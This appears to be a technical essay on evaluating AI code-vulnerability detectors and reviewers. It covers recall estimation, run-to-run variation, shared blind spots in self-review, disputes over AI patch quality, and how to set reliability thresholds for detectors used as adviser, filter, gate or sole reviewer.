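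Planted flaws tend to be easier to detect than real ones. Testers have to think of the flaws they plant, so they favour familiar mistakes, and their edits may leave traces such as an unused variable. Many real flaws come from a misunderstanding between developers who each wrote correct code, and those are hard to invent. A tester can reduce this bias by undoing old fixes in private code, which restores flaws that developers really made. The tester should then rerun the known attack, since later changes may have made the old flaw harmless.

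Planting several flaws in one file biases the result the other way. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) varied the number of flaws per file and found that models tended to stop after reporting a few. In C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when each file had one, 55% when it had three and 39% when it had nine. These models are old, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one. To measure recall on isolated flaws, a tester should plant one per file. If the code under review is likely to contain clusters of flaws, the tester should also measure recall on clusters.

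Detectors can miss many flaws even in deliberately vulnerable applications. *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time* (Sinanan-Singh, 2026) tested 21 models on 141 human-verified flaws in such applications, and the best model missed nearly 4 in 10.

### Comparing independent searches

Biologists estimate how many frogs live in a pond by catching some twice. Aggarwal and Singh credit the security researcher Dan Geer with applying this method to software. In their example, someone catches 41 frogs, marks them and lets them go. A week later, they catch 62 frogs, and 6 have marks. The second catch therefore contains 6 of the 41 marked frogs, or about 15%. If it contains the same share of all the frogs, the pond holds 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424.

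Capture-recapture compares two searches for flaws in the same code. The share of the second search's flaws that the first also finds is an estimate of the first search's recall. This doesn't require a list of known flaws, but the searches have to be independent and every flaw has to be equally easy to find.

A study that the security company Echo announced in November 2026 provides numbers to try it on. Echo's press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), says that Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched three widely used open source projects with the same harness and validation process. The projects were two Java libraries and a JavaScript package with more than 350 million downloads a month. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that each model ran once per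 project.

The models produced 446 findings. As Mitchell reports, Echo then removed repeated reports, unreachable issues, documented behaviour and false positives, which left 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and 1 by all three. Before the filtering, all three models had agreed on eight findings, so the filtering removed seven of them.

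Mythos had the most validated findings across the three projects combined, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on one of them, and only GLM-5.3 found some of the validated issues. The runs cost about $303 for Mythos, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3.

The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimator that extends capture-recapture to several searches. Suppose there are *N* issues and each search finds any given issue with probability *p*. For three searches, the expected numbers are:

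- missed by all three: *N*(1 − *p*)³
- found by exactly one: 3*Np*(1 − *p*)²
- found by exactly two: 3*Np*²(1 − *p*)

Squaring the middle expression and dividing by three times the last one gives the first, so

missed by all = (found by one)² / (3 × found by two)

For Echo's results, the estimated number of missed issues is 100² / (3 × 20), or about 167. Adding the 121 known issues gives a total of roughly 290, so the three models together would have missed more than half. The same equations give an average recall of about one in six per model.

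The estimate is fragile, partly because many of the 121 issues are unconfirmed. The models rated 55 of them high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit all 55. According to Smith, 31 kept their severity, 11 worked but did less damage than the model had claimed, and 13 didn't work at all. False findings inflate the estimate because different models seldom invent the same one, so they mostly add to the issues found by a single model. (Some of the 13 may be real, since GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits and Echo considered it the worst of the three at judging what could be exploited.)

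Deciding whether two reports describe the same issue also takes judgement. The table shows how the estimate changes if 24% of the issues are false, as in the tested group, and all of those came from a single model. It also shows how the estimate changes if ten pairs of reports each describe one issue in different words.

| Assumption | Found by one model | Found by two | Missed by all (estimate) | Total (estimate) |
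|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo's counts are right | 100 | 20 | 167 | 288 |
| 29 single-model issues are false | 71 | 20 | 84 | 176 |
| 10 pairs of single-model issues are the same | 80 | 30 | 71 | 182 |

Either change removes more than 100 issues from the total.

Differences between models can distort the estimate further. Suppose each model found every flaw of one kind and no others. Their lists would not overlap, and the formula would give an infinite estimate of unseen flaws even if the models had found everything. Something similar happened in the JavaScript package, where only Mythos found a flaw that lets an attacker crash a service with 512 bytes of input. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith that GPT-5.6 Sol had looked at the right code but for a different kind of attack, while GLM-5.3 never opened it.

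Differences between flaws have the opposite effect. *QuiLL* (2025) tested several models on known vulnerabilities and found that nearly all of them identified certain flaws with correct reasoning, while none did so for certain others. Easy flaws create overlap, which makes the searches look thorough, and flaws that no model can find never appear in the data. When flaws vary in difficulty but the searches are otherwise independent, Chao's formula gives a minimum for the number missed. Echo's shared harness could also hide flaws, since all three models would miss any flaw in code that the harness never showed them.

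Echo also sells a product that runs several models, so it has a reason to publicise low overlap. Outsiders can't yet check the matching because Echo hasn't named the projects while their maintainers are still dealing with the flaws. The 290 figure is therefore too uncertain to use as a count of flaws, but it is still good evidence that a single run of one model missed a lot in these projects. Each model missed issues that another found, and testing confirmed 31 of the 121 as severe.

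### Running the same model again

A model can miss a flaw in one run and find it in the next. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) measured this with a flaw he had already found by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. He gave OpenAI's o3 the relevant code 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. It also produced 28 false reports. When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. Those runs also turned up a similar flaw he hadn't known about.

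If a model finds a flaw in 8% of runs, ten runs have a 43% chance of all missing it (0.92¹⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% takes 36 runs.

Newer models are more consistent, but their results still vary. Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran 24 combinations of model and harness twice each on their production codebase. The 48 runs found 265 confirmed vulnerabilities. The best combination, which used GLM-5.3, found 60% of them in its two runs, and 38 of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one model.

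The table applies the frog calculation to five of the models, multiplying the numbers of flaws found in the two runs and dividing by the number found in both.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Both runs | Either run | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 160 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 130 | 137 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 89 | 70 | 120 | 128 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 105 | 120 |
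| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 23 |

Every estimate is far below the 265 flaws already confirmed. Gemma did worst, and its second run found everything from the first and little else. The calculation therefore implies that Gemma had found every flaw in the codebase, when it had found fewer than 1 in 11. Two runs of one model miss the same kinds of flaws, so their overlap indicates how many flaws that model could find with more runs, not how many the code contains. A vendor who offers consistent results as evidence that its detector finds every flaw is making this mistake. In Semgrep's access-check test, frontier models also found nearly the same flaws on every scan but missed about 85% of the total.

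Some misses are flaws that the detector found and then discarded. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, models rechecked their own findings before reporting them. An audit of 24 runs showed that the models kept 3,979 correct findings and discarded another 455, or about 10%, after allowing for duplicates. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98% of its correct findings, while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept only 77%. An evaluator should ask for the discarded findings as well as the final report.

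Variation between runs also complicates record-keeping. DZone describes three runs of the same prompt on the same application that found 3, 6 and 11 vulnerabilities. Many security teams assume a flaw has been fixed if it disappears from the next scan. With an AI detector, they should close a finding only when someone has fixed the code or shown the finding was wrong.

Because a detector's findings vary between runs, combining several runs raises recall. PentesterLab (2026) makes this point about a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws. Combining runs also combines their false alarms, so reviewers will have more findings to check. The test should use the same number of runs as the detector will get in practice. If a gate runs the detector once per change, it will nearly always miss a flaw that the detector finds in only 8 of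 100 runs.

### How many flaws a test needs

A detector that finds every flaw in a test could still have a true miss rate well above zero. If its miss rate is *m*, it has a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of catching all *n* flaws. With a miss rate of 10%, the chance of catching 10 out of 10 is 35%, so a perfect score proves little. The chance of a perfect score falls below 5% when the test has at least 29 flaws.

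In general, a detector that catches all *n* flaws has a miss rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It takes about 30 flaws without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 10%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. A test can allow a few misses if it includes more flaws:

| Miss rate to show, at 95% confidence | Flaws needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
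|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of flaws before the test, because someone who keeps adding flaws until the result looks good will eventually pass an inadequate detector.

Composer-2.5 missed 2 of the 21 flaws in its better result, a miss rate of about 10%. By the same arithmetic, the true rate could be as high as 27%. Sashiko's test was easily large enough to show a miss rate below 1%, but Sashiko missed 47% of the bugs. For most current detectors, low recall is a bigger obstacle than test size.

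The rule also holds only if the flaws are independent and resemble the ones the detector will face. Thirty missing length checks in the same developer's code may be little better as evidence than one, because a detector that catches one will probably catch them all. If every flaw in the test is a memory error, even 300 correct answers give no upper limit on how often the detector misses broken access rules.

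## Keep the reviewer independent when AI wrote the code

A detector's miss rate on human-written code may not hold for AI-written code. AI produces far more code, people read less of it, and the author and the reviewer may be the same model. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used AI coding agents daily at work, and Google's figure that agents generate 75% of its new code.

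### How often AI-written code is vulnerable

Published rates range from 12% to 56%, largely because the studies looked at different code.

The higher rates come from tasks that invite a mistake. Veracode, which sells security testing, gives models 80 coding tasks. Each task has several correct solutions and at least one that contains a known weakness, according to ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) adds 11 new models to the more than 100 it had already tested. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven older or smaller models 500 security-critical prompts and analysed the results with their own company's tool. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers read 1,080 GPT-4o samples, looking only for the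 weakness that each task was meant to provoke. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study of 7,703 files on GitHub that their developers attributed to AI tools.

| Study | Code | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Blain and Noiseux | Security-critical prompts, seven models | 56% |
| Veracode | 80 tasks, average of all models | 44% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | GPT-4o, checked by hand | 39% |
| Veracode | 80 tasks, GPT-5.5 (best of the 11 new models) | 32% |
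| *Securing AI-Generated Code* | AI-attributed files on GitHub | 12% |

The 56% is probably too high. A typical finding was `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves too little memory if `n` is large enough to make the multiplication overflow. For 1,055 findings, the tool proved that such a number exists, but not that any caller could supply it, so some of these are weaknesses and not vulnerabilities.

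The 12% is the only figure from code that people published, but it covers only weaknesses that a tool can detect, so it could be much too low. CodeQL found 34% of Firouzi and Ghafari's vulnerable samples, and a third of its warnings were wrong. The table has no rate for people doing the same tasks, so it can't show whether AI writes less secure code than people do.

Sun and colleagues tested current agents in real repositories and found that how often they write secure code depends heavily on the surrounding code. They took 20 known memory errors from five C and C++ projects, removed the code where each error had been, and asked agents to rewrite it from a short description. The agents worked in two copies of each project, one where similar code elsewhere included the necessary check and one where it didn't. The researchers then ran the new code on an input known to trigger the flaw. GPT-5.6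 Sol wrote working code without the flaw 91% of the time in the first copy and 42% of the time in the second. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average gap was 35 percentage points. A general reminder about security narrowed the gap for every model but didn't eliminate it for any of them.

If a project's other functions skip the length check, an agent asked to write `answer` might well skip it too. A flaw that a detector misses can therefore be repeated in new code.

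### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose a codebase has 1,000 flaws and two reviewers each miss 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 90 of the 100 flaws the first missed, leaving 10, or 1% of the total.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 100 of 1,000 flaws, and half of each reviewer's misses are the same 50 flaws that neither can see. Those 50 always get through. Each reviewer also misses 50 of the remaining 950, or about 5.3%. If those misses are independent, both reviewers miss the same 2 or 3 flaws (950 × 0.053²). In total, about 53 of the 1,000 flaws get through, or just over 5%.

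In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of the flaws, and a share *s* of those misses are flaws that neither can see, then

share that gets through = *sm* + (*m* − *sm*)² / (1 − *sm*)

| Share of each reviewer's misses that neither can see | Flaws that get past both (each misses 10%) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| All | 10.0% |

A shared blind spot of only 10% nearly doubles the number of flaws that get through. Making the reviewers better at finding flaws they can already see does little to fix this. In the example where 53 flaws get through, making both reviewers perfect on the 950 flaws outside the blind spot would catch only 2 or 3 more.

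### Does a model miss the flaws it writes?

Models recognise many flaws in their own code when asked. Sun and colleagues took code in which an agent had reproduced the known flaw and asked the same agent, in the same conversation, whether the code contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the flaw in 76% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64%. Each model reviewed at most 60 pieces of code, so the differences between them may be due to chance. Unprompted, Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in 12% of its final messages, and the other two never did.

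Asking the model that wrote the code to review it is therefore worthwhile, but it would miss 24% to 36% of these flaws. Blain and Noiseux had a similar result with older models, which recognised 70 of 89 flaws in their own code (79%). That test is weaker because it included no safe code, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own flaws, but a Mistral Large model also flagged 99% of the safe code in AWS's Deception Benchmark.

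Neither study had other models review the same code, so neither shows whether a model is worse at reviewing its own work. OpenAI has come closer to testing this, because its code reviewer is the same underlying model as Codex, its coding agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex led to an edit, compared with 53% on changes written by people. The reviewer also found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster when it had less thinking time.

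A shared blind spot would produce these results, but the bugs left in Codex's code may also be harder to find, or people may treat comments on an agent's work differently. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is still "similarly effective" on both kinds of code, which seems too favorable given their own recall results.

Evidence is mixed on whether different models make the same mistakes. The three models in Echo's study mostly reported different issues, which suggests that a second model would help. Failures overlapped much more in PatchBench, a test described by Wheeler in which agents repair C and C++ flaws. The best agent failed 41% of the 213 tasks, and 31% were too hard for every agent. So about three quarters of the best agent's failures were on tasks that every other agent also failed. But repair is a different job from detection, where the overlap could be smaller.

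A second reviewer also has to be good at finding the relevant flaws. Blain and Noiseux ran six conventional analysis tools on 90 flaws that their own tool had proved, and the six together found 2. These tools work quite differently from a language model, so their misses may well be independent of those of the model that wrote the code, but for these flaws that model's review of its own code was far more useful. Most of the flaws were arithmetic overflows, which Blain and Noiseux's tool specialises in, so the conventional tools would probably do better on other types.

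An organisation can measure the effect on its own code. It needs two models, A and B, and 100 confirmed flaws written by each. Both models then review all 200, along with repaired versions, in fresh sessions that don't reveal who wrote what. The results might be:

| | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws written by A | 60% | 75% |
| Flaws written by B | 70% | 65% |

On average, the models catch 62.5% of the flaws in their own code and 72.5% of those in each other's, a penalty of 10 percentage points for self-review. If the organisation tested only A's code, it couldn't tell whether B did better because of this penalty or because B is the better reviewer. If the two models disagree on 30% of the flaws, the margin of error on the penalty is about 8 points. The same test also measures the share of flaws that both models miss.

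### OpenAI's experience with its reviewer

OpenAI designed its reviewer to favour precision over recall. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, and a tool that nobody uses protects nothing. They want the reviewer to post comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes 20 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug would take half an hour to deal with later, the comment is worth posting only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. That threshold falls to 23% for a bug that would take two hours, and to 0.5% for a vulnerability that would take 100 hours. By this formula, OpenAI's choice makes sense for everyday bugs, but recall matters more for severe security flaws. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance through written instructions.

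The company makes the opposite choice when it trains coding models. Automated checks during training are meant to catch as many of the model's mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one reviewer for both jobs.

They also found that the reviewer caught more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, when it could see the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the change.

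By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day, as well as every change inside OpenAI. Developers edited their code after 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions were positive. These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure precision, because a developer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. They also don't measure how many flaws the reviewer missed. OpenAI reports that fewer accepted changes now need bug fixes later, but gives no number.

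Judging the comments is hard. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the post, Trębacz recalls that the experienced engineers OpenAI hired for the evaluation struggled to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. Trębacz also dismissed some comments on familiar code, and discovered only after an hour's work that Codex had been right.

*Scaling security reviews at 1Password* (Barker, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the reactions to SAGE, the company's in-house AI reviewer, were thumbs-down. 1Password responded by adding a stage that investigates the code around each finding. The reactions came from its product security reviewers, who may be stricter than ordinary developers, so the contrast with OpenAI's 80% doesn't show that SAGE was worse. 1Password also records the comments its reviewers leave on lines SAGE didn't flag. This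 list of possible misses is more useful for judging a gate than counts of reactions.

### What an AI review does to the human one

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee. In the talk, Trębacz says OpenAI already sees people relying on the reviewer this way, though the problem still seems small, judging by the number of issues that slip through.

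People who write code with AI may trust it too much. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a user study in which people with an AI assistant wrote markedly less secure code than people without one, yet were more confident in its security. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites work that found developers trusted AI output too much and skipped critical review. Neither result is about human reviewers who have just seen an AI report no vulnerabilities, and direct experiments on that are hard to find.

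If an AI reviewer makes the human reviewer less careful, the drop in care doesn't have to be enormous to cancel the AI's benefit. Suppose a human misses 20% of flaws when working alone. Adding an AI that independently misses half of them would cut the combined miss rate to 10%, provided the human stays as careful as before. If the human relaxes and misses 40%, the combined miss rate is 20%, the same as without the AI. If the human misses more than 40%, the code is less safe than it was without the AI.

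A team can test whether seeing the AI's verdict makes reviewers miss flaws by putting old flaws back into a sample of changes in a test copy of the project. Half of the reviewers see the AI's verdict before they start, and half see it only after recording their own. The sample should include flaws that the AI passed, because a clean verdict can mislead reviewers about those. If the reviewers who saw the verdict first miss more of them, the team should hide the AI's verdict until the human review is finished.

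### AI-written patches as a test case

A security patch is a useful test of AI-written code because the flaw it should remove is already known. Even so, researchers have disagreed sharply about how often AI fixes the flaw.

*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (1Password, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could repair six recently disclosed flaws in software including the Linux kernel and Chrome. Fixing each flaw completely required changes in several files, functions or code paths. Each model made 540 attempts per flaw, using nine prompts and three sets of working conditions. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix, leaving 6,080.

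Of these patches, 26.0% removed the flaw without causing other problems. Another 20.1% removed it but changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

The security company Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Wheeler reports that, by Trail of Bits' count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied.

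| What counts as success | Share of patches | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied exploit no longer works | 86% | Trail of Bits |
| The flaw is gone, with no new one | 46% | 1Password |
| The flaw is gone, with no new one, and the program otherwise behaves as before | 26% | 1Password |

Both figures can be right because blocking one exploit is much easier than removing a flaw. A patch to `answer` that rejected only a claimed length of 65,535 would count as a success in the first row and a failure in the other two. Trail of Bits itself says 86% is far too generous as a rate of complete repair. 1Password found that more than a third of the patches that did remove the flaw were fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, for example, both models often filtered dangerous characters from the input instead of replacing the unsafe component that processed it.

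Trail of Bits' criticism of the prompts is fair, but wrong guidance explains only part of the low success rate. 1Password reports 15% clean fixes with incorrect guidance and only 31% with correct guidance. The default settings and the ban on testing may have mattered more. 1Password replies that it was simulating constraints developers plausibly face, but accepts that they may have limited the models' performance.

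Both sides have a stake in the argument. Hussain (2026), who used to work at Trail of Bits, notes in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the company was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project to repair open source software. 1Password's paper, which criticises two of that project's patches, also launched 1Password's new research team.

1Password deliberately chose complex flaws, so the 26% is not a rate for ordinary ones either. Agents produced correct fixes about half the time on PatchBench's wider range of C and C++ flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best setups in early 2026 correctly repaired about 45 of 63 flaws (71%), up from 33 (52%) for an agent from 2025.

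1Password's grading also shows how two reviewers can share a blind spot. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had both models grade every patch, then averaged the grades because the models differed in how they graded their own work. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile flyingpenguin blog post that quotes the paper's less flattering results, points out that the automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

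For the Linux kernel flaw, 248 of 783 patches contained a known bug, and the automated grading caught it in only 24. The graders used the official fix as their answer key, but it contained the same bug, which the kernel's maintainers corrected one commit later. Having a second model check the patches didn't solve the problem, because both models relied on the same flawed fix. The researchers found all 248 by comparing the patches with the corrected fix, without using a model's judgement. The maintainers' mistake shows that people fail 1Password's standard too, though the study doesn't measure how often.

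Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running them, not just reading them, and to leave the final review to people who know the software. The reviewer should run some tests that the patch's author never saw. If the author of a patch for `answer` was given an attack message that falsely gives its length as 65,535 bytes, the reviewer can try one that gives 40,000, then send a message with the correct length to check that the function still replies.

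## Set the reliability bar for each use

How reliable a detector has to be depends on who would catch its mistakes, so the bar differs for each of the four uses: adviser, filter, gate and sole reviewer. A person can ignore mistakes from a detector that only advises, but a sole reviewer's mistakes go straight into the product.

### What each use needs

For an adviser, false alarms matter most, so the evidence needed is the precision of the findings that people will read. *Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) measures this for Xint, a commercial detector. Xint's researchers tried to trigger each of the most severe findings from scans of three projects. They failed for 3 of 17 in OpenSSL, 4 of 21 in Ghostscript and 6 of 27 in Postgres, or 20% overall. With only 65 findings, the true share could be from about 12% to 31%.

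Leano calls this a false positive rate of under 25%, but it is a false discovery rate. It is still the right measure for a team that reads only the top of the list. It can't be applied to the other 394 possible flaws Xint flagged in OpenSSL, and it doesn't measure what Xint missed.

A correct finding can also be too minor to act on. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes a week in 2009 when hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a rule-based tool. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. An adviser's precision should be measured as the share of its findings that somebody would fix. If the adviser is useless, the project still has its earlier reviews and tests, provided nobody cut them back.

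A filter does the most damage when it discards a warning about a real flaw, so its owner needs to know what share of real flaws it keeps for each type. Xiong and Zhang's best agent, for example, kept nearly all the SQL injection flaws but dismissed most of the weak hashing flaws. Du and colleagues report that companies expect a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, which is a reasonable minimum for each type. If the filter moves rejected warnings to a low-priority list instead of deleting them, people can recover them after a failure rather than relying only on later checks to find the flaws.

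Both errors do serious harm at a gate, and GitHub has so far avoided using its AI scanner as one. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026), the scanner comments on pull requests (proposed code changes), but its findings can't block a merge. GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) introduces a rule that can block a merge when passwords or keys are left in the code. GitHub doesn't explain the difference, but by default the rule blocks only secrets that match particular providers' known formats, which should produce few false alarms.

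That rule also checks that a scan of the latest version has finished. Any gate needs this check, because a scan that crashed or never started otherwise looks like a clean result. GitHub's AI scanner skips pull requests from forks, which are separate copies of a repository that outside contributors often use. Its standard scan of existing code selects which files to examine within a time limit (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*). A lack of findings may therefore mean that the scanner never examined the code.

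When a detector is the only reviewer, the vulnerabilities it misses reach users, so its miss rate matters most. Teams are strongly tempted to use a detector this way. In a survey of 200 security and technology leaders that Pogorelec cites, 40% named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge.

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documents a tool in public beta that allows this use. A policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code, and where Claude may approve them. Anthropic warns that a change can merge when only its author has looked at it. If the policy requires no human approvals, a bot's change can merge without any person seeing it. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change. An owner who wants a review first has to make approval conditional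 on one.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, reports that Anthropic advises most customers to begin in an observe-only mode, which shows what the policy would decide without enforcing it. A team can easily collect evidence this way by comparing those decisions with its human reviewers'. On Anthropic's own Claude Code team, which uses automated review as part of a broader process, merged changes more than doubled from June to September, while the share that developers later reverted fell by over 40%. These results are less useful for judging a vulnerability detector, because developers revert changes that visibly break something, and a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years.

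When a sole reviewer fails, the only protections left after release are monitoring, reports from outsiders, and a quick way to withdraw or repair the code. This use therefore makes sense only for code where a flaw would do little harm or the harm can be undone, unlike the theft of a customer database.

### Amazon's bar and Google's tolerance

AWS wants both the false positive rate and the miss rate below 10% before a detector goes into production. Separate limits prevent a detector from passing by flagging everything. But AWS doesn't say in its announcement how it arrived at 10%, and it applies the same bar to every use. It calls the bar generous and advises security teams to have people check high-risk code as well.

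Google limits the share of a check's findings that can be "effective false positives", meaning findings on which the developer takes no action. A check that stops a program from building must have none, and one that comments during code review must keep them below 10%. A correct warning that the developer misunderstands and ignores counts as an effective false positive, but a mistaken warning that prompts a useful tidy-up doesn't.

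Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each finding. Google disables an analyser if the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%. In January 2018, there were about 250 "Not useful" clicks and more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks a day, a ratio of about 5%.

Google's limits don't cover missed flaws. A check that caught one obvious flaw a year and passed everything else would satisfy them. These limits are sensible for tools that advise people, because someone also reviews every change to Google's code, but they would be a poor standard for a detector that replaces the reviewers.

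### Tool qualification in aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers have rules for when a tool may replace a check. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The companion standard DO-330 sets the requirements for five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. A tool's TQL depends on what the tool does and how much harm a failure of the aircraft's software could cause, which is rated from A (catastrophic) to D (minor).

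| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Performs a check, and its results also justify reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Performs a check and nothing more | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A detector that only automates one check would need TQL-5, which mainly requires the user to show that the tool does what the project needs. If the owner also uses its clean results to justify dropping human review, the detector needs TQL-4 for the two most critical levels of software. TQL-4 also requires evidence from the tool's development.

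ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, bases a tool's treatment on whether a fault in it could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely other measures are to prevent or catch that. The tool needs no qualification if those measures almost certainly would, and the strictest treatment if they probably wouldn't. For the most safety-critical functions, the standard then more strongly recommends validating the tool than relying on its past record.

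This principle applies well to AI detectors. A detector needs little proof while it advises alongside a full human review, but much more once that review stops. The standards also tie approval to a stated use and a particular version. Under ISO 26262, a good record counts only for the version that produced it. An approval for an AI detector should likewise name the model version, prompt, harness and settings, and should lapse when any of them changes. In AWS's tests, changing only the prompt changed every model's error rates.

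Output that varies between runs is harder to accommodate. DO-178B, which DO-178C replaced, allowed only deterministic tools to qualify, meaning tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. The US Federal Aviation Administration interpreted this to permit variation that doesn't affect the output's intended use. But when a detector finds a flaw in one run and misses it in the next, the variation does affect its intended use. Its evaluator has to run each test several times and estimate a miss rate, whereas a conventional tool would pass or fail.

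Both standards rely on showing that a tool meets written requirements, such as reporting every use of a banned function, and neither sets a maximum miss rate. Nobody can write an equally precise requirement for finding vulnerabilities. The standards also mainly address accidental faults, whereas an attacker can search for the kinds of flaw that a popular detector misses.

### From harm to a threshold

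An organisation can instead derive its threshold from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a year, of which 100 are vulnerable when they arrive for review. It estimates that 1 in 40 flaws that reach users leads to a $2 million breach, so each flaw that reaches users costs $50,000 on average. If the company can accept an expected loss of $500,000 a year, it can tolerate 10 such flaws a year.

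If the detector is the sole reviewer, the company can accept 10 misses among the 100 flaws, a miss rate of 10%. That rate would let through 10 flaws a year on average, but more than 10 in about four years out of ten. To keep the number at 10 or below in 19 years out of 20, the company needs a miss rate of about 6%. If people also review the changes and catch half of the flaws the detector misses, the company can accept 20 misses.

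| Arrangement | Highest acceptable miss rate | Test flaws needed if it misses none |
|---|---|---|
| Sole reviewer, 10 flaws a year on average | 10% | 29 |
| Sole reviewer, above 10 in only one year out of 20 | 6% | 49 |
| Gate, followed by people who catch half of what it passes | 20% | 14 |

The last column uses the same calculation as the rule of three, at 95% confidence. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 missed 28% of the known flaws. A detector with that miss rate would let 28 flaws a year through as sole reviewer, or 14 with the human review, so it would fail in all three arrangements. Newer models may do better, but the company would have to measure that.

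People may not have to review every change. Suppose the detector misses 20% of flaws, and the 1,000 riskiest changes contain 60 of the 100 flaws. If people review only those changes and catch 80% of the flaws the detector missed there, about 2 flaws get through from the risky changes and 8 from the rest. That roughly meets the company's limit, and people read only a tenth of the changes. This works only if the company can tell which changes are risky, and it can test that against past vulnerabilities.

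The limit on false alarms comes from the number of flaws caught. With 90% recall, the detector catches 90 flaws. For half of its findings to be right, it may raise at most 90 false alarms on the 9,900 safe changes, and 90/9,900 is about 0.9%. The same calculation shows how far apart Amazon's and Google's limits are:

| Limit | False alarms a year | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
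| Amazon's bar | 990 | 10% | 8% |
| Half of the findings right | 90 | 0.9% | 50% |
| Google's tolerance in code review | 10 | 0.1% | 90% |

(The last row treats every false alarm as one that developers reject, and every correct finding as one they act on.)

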